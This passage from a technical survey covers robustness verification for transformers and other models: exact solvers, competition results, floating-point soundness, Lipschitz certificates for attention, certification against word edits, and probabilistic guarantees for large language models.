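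The solver searches for the closest misclassified input within a given distance ε. If it finds one and proves that no other is closer, the distance to that input is the true safe radius. Solvers for such programmes also enclose products and split their ranges internally, so the answer is exact only up to a small numerical tolerance.

The test model was very small, with one layer, two attention heads of four entries each, and about 1,600 neurons. It predicts whether a car on a motorway is about to leave its lane, using 14 features, such as speed and distance from the lane centre, at each of ten time steps. Like the models of the 2020 transformer verifier, it uses layer normalisation without the division. Liao and colleagues allowed changes only to the last time step, but the problem still had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

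On five test inputs, the plain encoding took an average of 39 minutes, and at least one run reached the one-hour limit. Two additions reduced the average to under four minutes and the longest run to 11:

- **Bounds on the weights.** As with the softmax, a sparsemax weight takes its lowest and highest values at two opposite corners of the score box. The resulting intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1.
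- **Searching outwards in rings.** The solver first looks for counterexamples at distances from 0 to 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. Early searches have tighter bounds because the perturbations are small, and if time runs out, the rings already searched still give a certified radius.

### Comparison with plain feedforward networks

When two models are compared by their exact radii, a difference in robustness can't be due to the verifier being looser on one of them. Liao and colleagues built a feedforward model for comparison by replacing the transformer's attention block with a small ReLU network, keeping the number of parameters similar. The transformer was slightly more accurate, at 98.3% compared with 97.5%.

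On 60 inputs, the transformer had the larger safe radius in 26 cases and the smaller one in 32, with two ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a few slow cases, the comparison used a lower bound on the transformer's radius, but only where this was enough to show that the transformer's radius was larger.

A second test gave a clearer result. It used five trained models of each kind and checked 20 inputs per model at an ℓ1 distance of 0.01. The feedforward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. In the other 31 cases, the transformers' average safe radius was 0.0041. This is good evidence that attention reduced robustness on this task, but the test covered only one dataset and one tiny architecture, with sparsemax instead of softmax.

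### Attention with no normalisation at all

Lightning self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the attention scores directly as weights. Its output multiplies queries, keys and values, which are all linear functions of the input, so the output is a cubic polynomial in the input. With two classes and a linear final layer, the decision boundary is the set of inputs where a cubic polynomial equals zero. The safe radius under the ℓ2 distance is the distance from the input to the nearest point on this boundary.

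*A Numerical Study of Robustness Verification for Lightning Self-Attention*, a 2026 workshop paper, measures how hard this nearest-point problem is. If the boundary is smooth at the nearest point, the line from the input meets it there at a right angle. One can therefore find the nearest point by solving a system of polynomial equations for all points with this property and picking the closest. The number of solutions for a typical input, including those with complex coordinates, is called the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary, and is 4 for an ellipse.

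For a generic cubic boundary in n dimensions, the degree is 3(2^n − 1), which is 9 for a curve in the plane and about 3.1 million for a boundary in 20 dimensions, so listing every candidate would quickly become impossible as n grows. The paper's computations gave far lower degrees for lightning self-attention than for generic cubics, though they still varied with the sequence length, the embedding and output dimensions, and the rank of the attention matrix.

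Only solutions with real coordinates are points on the boundary, and their number depends on the input. For example, four lines from the centre of an ellipse meet the curve at right angles, but only two do from a point far outside it. For a small architecture, the paper maps the regions with different numbers of real solutions, using two-dimensional slices of the input space. The results concern the difficulty of exact certification and do not provide a verifier for practical transformers.

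### Transformers in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives some idea of how transformers compare with ReLU networks. The α,β-CROWN team built its vision transformer benchmark from the GenBaB work. The benchmark has two models, one with two layers and one with three, and each has three attention heads. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The team removed images that a strong attack could cause the model to misclassify or that a basic version of CROWN could certify, and kept 100 per model.

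For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues list results on this benchmark for only three of the seven ranked tools. The table compares these with the same tools' results on ReLU networks. A case counts as solved if the tool gave a correct proof or a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 83 | 67 |
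| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 86 | 112 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 | 103 | 153 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |

The three image benchmarks all had a limit of 100 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN solved about the same share of cases on the transformers as on CIFAR-100 classifiers with at least 30 times as many parameters. However, the CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to certify, while the transformers were trained mainly against attacks. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 cases also have known counterexamples, whereas α,β-CROWN proved robustness in all 125 transformer cases it solved.

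The number of uncertain inputs may matter more than the number of parameters. Another benchmark includes image generators, some built with vision transformers, and its models have 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Three tools solved all 21 of its cases. These models have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly, which is impractical with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

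These figures are one competition out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next one, held in Lisbon.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All of these methods prove statements about functions on real numbers, but a deployed model uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds after almost every operation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. A margin computed as

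(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ − 0.5

is 0.5 in real arithmetic and −0.5 in single precision. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives the correct answer, so the result depends on the order of the operations. Different processors add long sums in different orders, and can therefore disagree about the same input.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and rounding errors are usually much smaller than the margin. But a binary search for a certified radius ends where the lower bound is barely positive, and an attack may stop where the margin is barely negative, so a tiny error can change the verdict in either case.

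This caused problems in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly in the organisers' environment, and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The choice between the strict and tolerant rules can greatly affect scores. In one benchmark, each of the 50 cases contains a planted counterexample, so any claimed proof must be wrong. The tool CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT claimed 12. The strict rule awarded points for all 30, whereas the tolerant rule counted them as errors. These wrong proofs may come from bugs as well as rounding. The tolerant rule can also penalise a correct proof, because it can accept a "counterexample" whose margin is still slightly positive.

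Rounding errors in a verifier's own arithmetic can also produce a false certificate. Suppose a verifier keeps three significant digits and computes a lower bound on the margin as 1.006 + 1.006 − 2.014, which is −0.002. Rounding each number to nearest gives 1.01 + 1.01 − 2.01 = 0.01, which wrongly certifies robustness. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which Singh and colleagues used for feedforward networks, prevents this. It rounds the added terms down and the subtracted term up, so the bound becomes 1.00 + 1.00 − 2.02 = −0.02, which is inconclusive but sound.

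Outward rounding covers only rounding errors in the verifier's calculation of the real-valued bound. To cover the model as it actually runs, the verifier must also widen each interval by the largest rounding error the model could make. For a sum of n products in single precision, this error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, for any order of addition, barring overflow and underflow. With 256 products, the factor is about 0.000015. The software routine that computes exponentials needs a similar error limit.

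When an exact solver uses the sparsemax encoding, each input must either pass each test by at least a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶, or fail it. The solver would therefore miss any counterexample that passes a test by less than this constant. Setting the constant to zero would avoid this problem, because both outcomes give the same weights at an exact tie, though the solver's own numerical tolerance would remain.

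Many published results for transformers do not include these protections. For example, *Vertex-Softmax* proves soundness for real arithmetic, but its reported certificates use ordinary floating-point arithmetic unless marked otherwise. The paper also describes a version of its softmax step that uses interval arithmetic. Among the competition tools, PyRAT came second on the vision transformer benchmark, and its developers describe its bounds as sound under floating-point arithmetic.

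## Certificates from limits on how fast attention can change

Bound propagation and branch and bound start again for every input, because their intervals and relaxations depend on the perturbation set. A Lipschitz constant is a single number for the whole model that yields a certificate for any input. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

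For a smooth function, L is the steepest slope anywhere. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and serves as a Lipschitz bound.

Suppose the margin at x₀ is M and its Lipschitz constant is L. Moving the input by a distance ε lowers the margin by at most Lε, so the margin stays positive as long as ε is below M/L, which is therefore a certified radius.

In practice, L usually bounds how fast the whole vector of class scores can change. The margin M is the dot product of that vector with another that has 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The second vector has length √2, so under the ℓ2 distance the margin changes at most √2 times as fast as the scores, and the certified radius is M/(√2 L). If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L is 2, the radius is 1.4/2.83, or about 0.495. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the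 certificate needs only the scores from one forward pass.

### How loose one number can be

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so the usual approach is to multiply bounds for the individual layers. Under ℓ2, a matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far too high, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and 0.5, and the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer's constant is 2, which makes the product 4.

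Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a weak certificate. The margin from the earlier ReLU example, 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, is 0.5 at x = 0. ReLU(x) and −x each have a constant of 1, so adding them gives a bound of 2 and a certified radius of 0.25. The exact constant is 1, which gives a radius of 0.5. But linear bound propagation certifies this margin for every ε. The Lipschitz constant measures how steep the slope is but not its direction, and this margin slopes only to the left of zero, where moving away from zero raises it.

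### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention can change arbitrarily fast. A small example shows why. Take three positions with the inputs t, c and −c, and let each number serve as its own query, key and value. The output at the first position is

(t·exp(t²) + c·exp(ct) − c·exp(−ct)) / (exp(t²) + exp(ct) + exp(−ct)).

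At t = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. With c = 100, raising t from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 57.5. This happens because a query of zero gives equal weight to two distant values, and a tiny change in the query shifts weight towards one of them. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite L holds for every input.

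Kim and colleagues' general proof has the same structure. When the input at one position is zero, the slope of the output at that position contains the variance of the inputs at all positions, which has no upper limit. The result holds for every ℓp norm.

If the inputs stay within a bounded range, attention's Lipschitz constant is finite, but it may be too large to be useful. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to attention small, but because it divides by the standard deviation, its own output can change very steeply.

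### Replacing dot products with distances

To fix this, Kim and colleagues score each pair of positions by the negative squared distance between query and key, again divided by the square root of the number of entries. In the example, the first position's scores are now 0 for itself and −(t − c)² and −(t + c)² for the other two positions. If c is large, the distant positions get almost no weight. The slope at t = 0 is at most about 1.65 for any c.

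This works only if queries and keys use the same matrix. Each position's query is then at distance zero from its own key, so a distant position can never get much weight. With different matrices, a position's own key may be as far from its query as any other key, and two distant values can again get similar weights.

The resulting bound is finite, but under ℓ2 it grows roughly as √N log N for N positions. With 65 positions, one head of 64 entries and weight matrices that don't lengthen any vector, Kim and colleagues' formula gives about 10 for a single attention layer. Multiplying the bounds for six such layers gives more than a million, even without residual connections.

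Replacing dot products with distances did little harm to performance in a small language-modelling test, in which transformers predicted the next character of English text. With a fixed learning rate, the best error (average negative log-likelihood) was 1.017 for dot products and 1.008 for distances with shared matrices. The distance-based model needed 12 layers to reach its best error, while the dot-product model needed 8. Among shallow models, the distance-based ones did worse at equal depth. But dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers, while distance-based ones trained with up to 18. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the best error to 1.029.

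*LipsFormer* (2023) instead uses the cosine of the angle between query and key, with a small added term to prevent division by zero. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant without requiring queries and keys to share a weight matrix.

### CertViT: adapting pretrained vision transformers

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from a pretrained model. It replaces the model's dot-product attention with the distance-based version and trains the new attention layers while the others stay fixed. It then alternates two steps on each layer. The first moves every weight slightly towards zero to lower the Lipschitz bound. The second adjusts the weights to keep the layer's outputs on the training data close to the original ones. A final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

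With these steps, CertViT reduced the product of the layer bounds from 8.2 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1 for a CIFAR-10 transformer with four million parameters. The table shows the results for four datasets. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images, and the true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Data, ℓ2 distance | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
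|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.4% | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 55.3% | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 42.4% | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

An ℓ2 distance of 36/255 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness level.

Attention seems to be a large part of the difficulty. With the same method on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network kept 81.2% clean accuracy and reached 69.1% certified accuracy, more than twice the transformer's.

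Gupta and Verma also applied CertViT to 14 transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Only the two smallest had certified accuracy above zero. ViT-T/16 reached 21.7%, with 57.9% clean accuracy, and DeiT-T reached 17.3%, with 67.2% clean accuracy. The largest ViT still classified 74.8% of test images correctly under attack, so its certified accuracy of zero mostly reflects a loose bound, which was still 1.7 billion after CertViT.

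CertViT also carries a small risk of unsoundness. It estimates singular values by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the largest singular value from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates the Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius too large.

### Bounding the change around one input

A certificate for x₀ only needs to limit how far the output can move from its value at x₀. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) computes a limit, δ, that holds for every input within ε of x₀. The prediction is safe if the margin exceeds √2 δ. Such a limit is a weaker condition than a local Lipschitz bound, which must hold between any two points in the neighbourhood.

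Write X for the matrix of inputs at all positions, P(X) for the attention weights and W for the combined value and output matrices. For a single head, the change in the attention output splits into two parts:

P(X′)X′W − P(X)XW = P(X)(X′ − X)W + (P(X′) − P(X))X′W.

The first part keeps the attention weights fixed, so it is linear in the perturbation, and a singular value gives its exact maximum. The second part contains the change in the weights. The softmax has Lipschitz constant 1, so the weights change by at most as much as the scores. The scores change by a term proportional to ε plus one proportional to ε². The bound on the second part grows with the square of the input's size, as the slope did in the example with c.

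The method therefore still needs a model with small inputs and weights. Havens and colleagues kept dot-product attention but replaced layer normalisation with a step that shortens a vector only if it exceeds a set length. They also limited the attention weights and kept the Lipschitz constant of the feedforward layers to at most 1.

For one attention layer with its residual connection, the bound was very tight. At ε = 0.1, an attack moved the output by 0.286, and the bound was 0.294. A local Lipschitz bound from earlier work gave 197.

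For a whole network, the limit on the change in one layer's output becomes the ε for the next layer. This step discards the direction of the change. The table compares the certified accuracy of this method, LoFAST, with that of the α,β-CROWN verifier for small vision transformers, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at two ℓ2 distances.

| Layers | CROWN, 0.02 | LoFAST, 0.02 | CROWN, 0.05 | LoFAST, 0.05 | CROWN time | LoFAST time |
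|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.2% | 29.1% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 6.7 s | 0.055 s |
| 4 | 42.9% | 28.9% | failed | 11.9% | 13.3 s | 0.077 s |
| 5 | 44.7% | 27.6% | failed | 8.3% | 20.4 s | 0.094 s |

The failures were numerical overflows, and CROWN ran out of memory at six layers. LoFAST is over a hundred times faster, but at 0.1 it certified only 3.0% of images with three layers and none with five. The tables do not list clean accuracy for these models, so it is unclear how many of the uncertified images the models misclassified even without perturbation.

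Havens and colleagues combined the two methods by running LoFAST first and passing only the undecided images to CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at 0.05, certified accuracy rose from 14.35% with CROWN alone to 20.03%, and the time per image fell from 6.06 to 4.17 seconds. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, certified accuracy rose from 27.45% to 29.51%. At 0.02, the combination certified no more images than CROWN alone on either dataset, but took less than half the time.

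### Does limiting the model cost accuracy?

A small Lipschitz constant L does not by itself prevent a model from fitting the data, though this is a common objection to Lipschitz limits. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides L by 1,000 and leaves every prediction unchanged. But it also divides the margin by 1,000, so the certified radius stays the same. It is harder to keep the margin large relative to L. Havens and colleagues found this trade-off in their models, where the strictest weight limits lowered both the sensitivity bound and clean accuracy.

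In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much enforcing such bounds reduces language models' performance. They capped the weights after every training step, removed layer normalisation and divided attention scores by the number of entries in each query vector instead of its square root. They also replaced each residual sum x + f(x) with a weighted average of x and f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can double the bound at every layer, reaching 4,096 after 12 layers, while the average keeps it at 1.

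A model with 145 million parameters and a computed bound of 10 on its sensitivity predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Relaxing the limits let the model match the baseline, but the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, too large to be useful for certification. That bound is probably extremely loose, since the relaxed model's largest activation on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The accuracy loss therefore comes from keeping the computed bound small, and a model whose actual sensitivity is small might lose less.

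They found no such loss of accuracy for a small feedforward network on CIFAR-10, where two networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 both had about 45% clean accuracy. The network with the smaller bound held up better under attack.

A finite limit on how fast attention can change doesn't guarantee robustness either. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compared small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 under a two-step attack at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. Ordinary attention had 87.1% clean accuracy and 22.4% under attack. Distance-based attention had 79.7% and 13.4%, and LipsFormer had 71.1% and 4.2%. The paper's own method, which penalises steep local derivatives of attention during training, reached 85.1% and 48.3%. A two-step attack is weak, though, and none of these figures are certified.

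The best certified results for a model in the transformer family come from one without attention. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, built it from a vision transformer that mixes information by shifting some image channels to neighbouring positions. They list its accuracy with that of CHORD LiResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255.

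| Data | LipShiFT | CHORD LiResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8%, 63.2% | 87.0%, 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3%, 34.1% | 62.1%, 50.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.2%, 28.1% | 48.4%, 37.0% |

LiResNet was also trained on artificially generated images, but these explain little of the gap, since they raised LipShiFT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only two points. LipShiFT's certificates are also questionable because Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound at test time by one minus the dropout rate (the share of values randomly set to zero during training). This is valid only if the model scales down its activations by the same factor at test time. Common libraries such as PyTorch rescale activations during training instead, which would make the reduced bound too small.

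Menon and colleagues' table also casts doubt on the claim that CertViT beats earlier methods on convolutional networks. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, Gupta and Verma report 57.3% certified accuracy for CertViT and 49.3% for GloRo, an earlier method. Menon and colleagues list 60.0% for GloRo on the same architecture, so CertViT's apparent gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

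## Certifying against changed, added and deleted words

A certified radius for a text classifier describes a ball around a word's embedding, but people edit text by replacing, adding and deleting whole words. Almost none of the points in the ball are embeddings of actual words, and the ball may leave out the replacements that matter.

Suppose "good" has the embedding (0, 0), "great" has (3, 0) and "poor" has (0, 2). A ball around "good" needs a radius of at least 3 to contain "great", but then it also contains "poor", for which a sentiment classifier should change its prediction. Real embeddings have the same problem. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) showed that some types of invalid substitution are hard to detect from the similarity of word embeddings.

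Some certified balls are too small to contain any other word, so the certificates cover no change of wording. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who certify which position receives the most attention, used ℓ∞ distances of 0.001 to 0.002 on pretrained models. By their calibration, this is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

### Enclosing a list of synonyms

The alternative is to list the allowed replacements for each word, which makes the perturbation set finite. If each of 10 words has 5 options, counting the original, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sentences. A model that processes 1,000 sentences per second would need 2.7 hours to check them all. With 20 words, there are about 95 trillion sentences, and the check would take about 3,000 years. But if at most two of the 10 words may change, there are only 761 sentences, so it makes sense to check them all and get an exact answer.

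For larger sets, the verifier encloses the options at each position in a region and passes all the regions through the model together. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) did this with interval bounds. Each coordinate of the embedding gets an interval from the lowest to the highest value among the word's options. Together these intervals form a box, so ten boxes, one per position, cover all 9.8 million sentences. The paper also derived interval rules for multiplication and softmax, which let it bound attention layers and LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time).

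A box also contains points that mix coordinates from different options. Suppose "film" has the embedding (0, 0) and "movie" has (2, 2), and the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The result is 0 for both words, but the box allows anything from −2 to 2. A zonotope with one shared noise term, (1 + e, 1 + e), gives exactly 0. Computing the subtraction for each word separately and then taking the interval also gives 0. For ten words with five options each, this second method needs 50 small calculations instead of millions, but it works only until the model combines different positions.

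The 2019 paper also trained its models to keep the interval bounds tight. Under adversarial word substitutions, these models reached 75% accuracy on both IMDB film reviews and SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related. Models trained instead with substituted sentences added to their data reached 35% on IMDB and 71% on SNLI. They probably did worse on IMDB because reviews are much longer than SNLI sentences and give an attacker more combinations of substitutions to try.

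Bonaert and colleagues applied their zonotope verifier, DeepT, to synonym attacks on transformers. They report the first certificates for long sequences in which any synonym can replace each word. DeepT had a high success rate on sequences where enumeration would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. This ratio depends heavily on the length of the text, because adding a word with five options multiplies the enumeration time by five but gives the verifier only one more position to process.

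A zonotope can also enclose several paraphrases of a whole sentence. Zhang, Huang and colleagues centred one on the average of five paraphrases of equal length. Each paraphrase has one noise term, which shifts all the positions towards that paraphrase at once, so the zonotope keeps the links between words that change together. The zonotope was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ball they used for comparison. They tested two attention heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, on three sets of paraphrases. Both heads passed every test on the ball. On the paraphrases, the most-attended position was provably stable in 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other.

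This construction can cover values well outside the range of the paraphrases themselves. If a coordinate is 0 in one sentence and 2 in another, the average is 1 and each sentence adds a noise term of size 1, so the coordinate ranges from −1 to 3. For two sentences, a single noise term would cover exactly 0 to 2.

### Why added and deleted words are harder

Substituting synonyms produces a huge number of sentences, but the region for each position stays fairly small. Deleting up to two of ten words gives at most 56 sentences, but the third position may then hold the third, fourth or fifth word of the original. A box around three unrelated words is so wide that the bounds are likely to be useless. Deletions also change the number of positions, and therefore the number of terms in each softmax.

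Transformers add a position encoding to each word's embedding, because attention alone ignores word order. Deleting one word therefore changes the input for every word after it, even though the words themselves don't change.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) certifies recurrent networks against changed, added and deleted words with a method called ARC. The user defines the allowed perturbations with rules and limits how often each may apply. For example, one rule might delete "to" or "the" at most once, and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" at most once. Applied to "to the movie", these rules give nine sentences, including "the film" and "to movies".

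An LSTM updates a single state vector after each word. ARC groups partial sentences by how much of the original they cover and how many edits of each kind they contain, and keeps one box of possible states for each group. For example, suppose a sentence has ten words with four alternatives each, and up to two words can be replaced and two others repeated. There are 28,536 combinations of edits, but at most 90 groups. ARC computes each group's box from the boxes of a few earlier groups.

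### Attention as a running average

ARC relies on an LSTM's next state depending only on the previous state and the next word. Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier words. A verifier could store them all in the state, but this takes more memory and makes the boxes looser. For example, suppose the text is "A B", each word has one synonym ("a" and "b"), and exactly one word changes. The possible texts are "a B" and "A b". A box that covers both lists of keys also covers the keys for "a b", which has two changes.

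ARC-Tran, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, developed from ARC, avoids storing the lists. In a decoder-only transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the classifier uses the output at the last one. Write s_i for the last position's attention score for position i, and v_i for the value there. The output is a weighted average of the values, which can be built up one word at a time:

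g_i = log(exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(s_i))

f_i = f_{i−1} + w_i(v_i − f_{i−1}), where w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(g_{i−1}) + exp(s_i)).

The calculation starts with g_1 = s_1 and f_1 = v_1. Here g_i is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials so far, and f_i is the average so far. For example, let the exponentials be 1, 2 and 1 and the values 0, 3 and 6. After the first word, the average is 0. The second word has 2/3 of the total weight so far, which moves the average to 2. The third has 1/4, which moves it to 2 + (6 − 2)/4 = 3. The ordinary formula also gives (1 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3.

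Each step needs only g and f from the previous step, so ARC's grouping also works here. The update for f uses the output of the update for g, which is why the title describes the transformer as a two-layer recurrent network.

Plain intervals lose precision in the update for f because f_{i−1} appears twice. ARC-Tran therefore computes the update in two equivalent ways and keeps the overlap of the results. Suppose the old average lies in [0, 1], the new value in [2, 3] and the weight w in [0.25, 0.75]. The formula above gives [0.25, 3.25]. The equivalent form v + (1 − w)(f − v) gives [−0.25, 2.75], so the overlap is [0.25, 2.75]. Checking only the endpoints would give the exact range, [0.5, 2.5], because a weighted average increases with both numbers and is linear in the weight.

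ARC-Tran handles position encodings by keeping each word separate from its position. If the j-th original word ends up at position i, its input is the embedding of word j plus the encoding of position i. For example, deleting "to" from "to the" moves "the" to position 1, so the verifier adds the encoding of position 1 to the embedding of "the". Applying ARC to the usual sum of embedding and encoding would keep the encoding of position 2, and the bounds would describe an input the model never receives.

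### Results and the limit of one layer

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested ARC-Tran on SST2, the two-class version of the film review data, with up to two repeated words and two synonym substitutions. The transformer had one layer with two attention heads and no layer normalisation. The perturbation sets were small enough to enumerate, so the last column of the table gives the true robust accuracy.

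| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.9% | 9.1% | 63.3% |
| Randomly edited examples | 80.5% | 9.0% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially edited examples | 79.8% | 14.2% | 71.2% |
| ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.2% | 64.8% | 72.7% |

Compared with training on adversarial edits, training with ARC-Tran's bounds makes the model much easier to certify but only slightly more robust. The normally trained model is robust on 63.3% of the test sentences, but the verifier can prove this for only 9.1%.

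The recurrence restricts the method to one layer because f and g depend on the query of the position whose output they compute. A second layer needs the first layer's output at every position, and each position has its own query and so its own running average. The verifier would again have to store all the earlier keys and values, which the recurrence was meant to avoid. The recurrence is also slow on graphics processors because it processes words in sequence rather than in parallel, as ordinary attention does.

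### Voting over random edits

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing its layers, so it works for a model of any size or design. It classifies many randomly changed copies of the input and takes a vote. The certificate is based on how much an edit can shift the votes.

Randomly deleting words allows a simple argument that also covers edits that change the text's length. Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability 0.9, and 80% of the votes go to the correct class. If someone inserts a word, the procedure deletes it with probability 0.9, and what remains then has the same distribution as before. The correct class therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the votes. After four insertions it still has at least 52%, a majority, but a fifth lowers the bound to below half. Similar reasoning gives at least 78% after one deletion and 70% after one replacement.

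CERT-ED (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses random deletion in this way to certify against any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a total number of edits. Earlier smoothing methods for text covered only some types of edit. One of them, *SAFER* (2020), votes over random synonym substitutions and reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB with BERT, a model too large for the interval methods of the time.

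These certificates apply to the vote, so they don't show that the underlying model is robust when used alone. The share of votes is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Each prediction also takes many runs of the model.

### Guarantees for large language models

No published method proves how a current large language model behaves under every allowed rewording of a prompt. According to *Vertex-Softmax*, the available guarantees concern wrappers around the model, distributions of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces at runtime.

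Smoothing can certify a filter, a separate classifier that decides whether a request may reach the model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certified a smoothed safety detector based on GPT-4o for an average of 2.02 token substitutions on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The certificate covers the detector's decision but not the model's response to a request that gets through. Two substitutions is also a small number, because an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

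Testing a random sample of prompts or responses gives an upper limit on how often failures occur. If none of 1,000 random prompts causes a failure, the failure rate for that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and a few prompts could still fail every time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of confidence interval to the responses to a single prompt. Its algorithm first explores continuations that seem likely to be harmful based on the model's internal features, which helps it prove a lower bound on the probability of harm.

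*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the distribution of a network's responses to a single prompt deterministically, rather than by sampling. It does this by resolving every response whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.90 pass a check, 0.03 fail it and 0.07 remain unresolved. The probability of failure then lies between 0.03 and 0.10. This guarantee covers only the original prompt, so a reworded prompt needs a new calculation.

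Researchers have so far bounded the internal calculations of networks up to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether the most-attended position stays the same when all the embeddings change slightly. The table compares the share of cases that passed with the share in which attacks found no counterexample.

| Parameters, layer | ℓ∞ distance | Passed | No counterexample found | Time per input |
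|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| 124 million, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| 355 million, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min |

Only the first-layer result is a proof, because the results for deeper layers rely on an error estimate that the method gets by sampling. The second-layer tests used inputs of just eight tokens.

They also tested the smaller model's next-token prediction at a distance of 0.002. In 45 of 50 cases, the top prediction stayed ahead of the other 19 most likely tokens. It stayed ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 cases. These results also use the sampled error estimate, and the distance is still far too small to include a change of word.

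## Why one tree is easy to verify and an ensemble is hard

A verifier doesn't have to relax anything in a decision tree, because the tree's output is constant on each leaf box, the axis-aligned region of inputs that reach a given leaf. For example, a path that requires x₁ ≤ 0.6 and then x₂ > 0.75 leads to a box containing every input that meets both conditions. The boxes of one tree never overlap, and together they fill the input space. Verification becomes hard when an ensemble adds the outputs of many trees, each of which divides the space differently.

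### The exact answer for one tree

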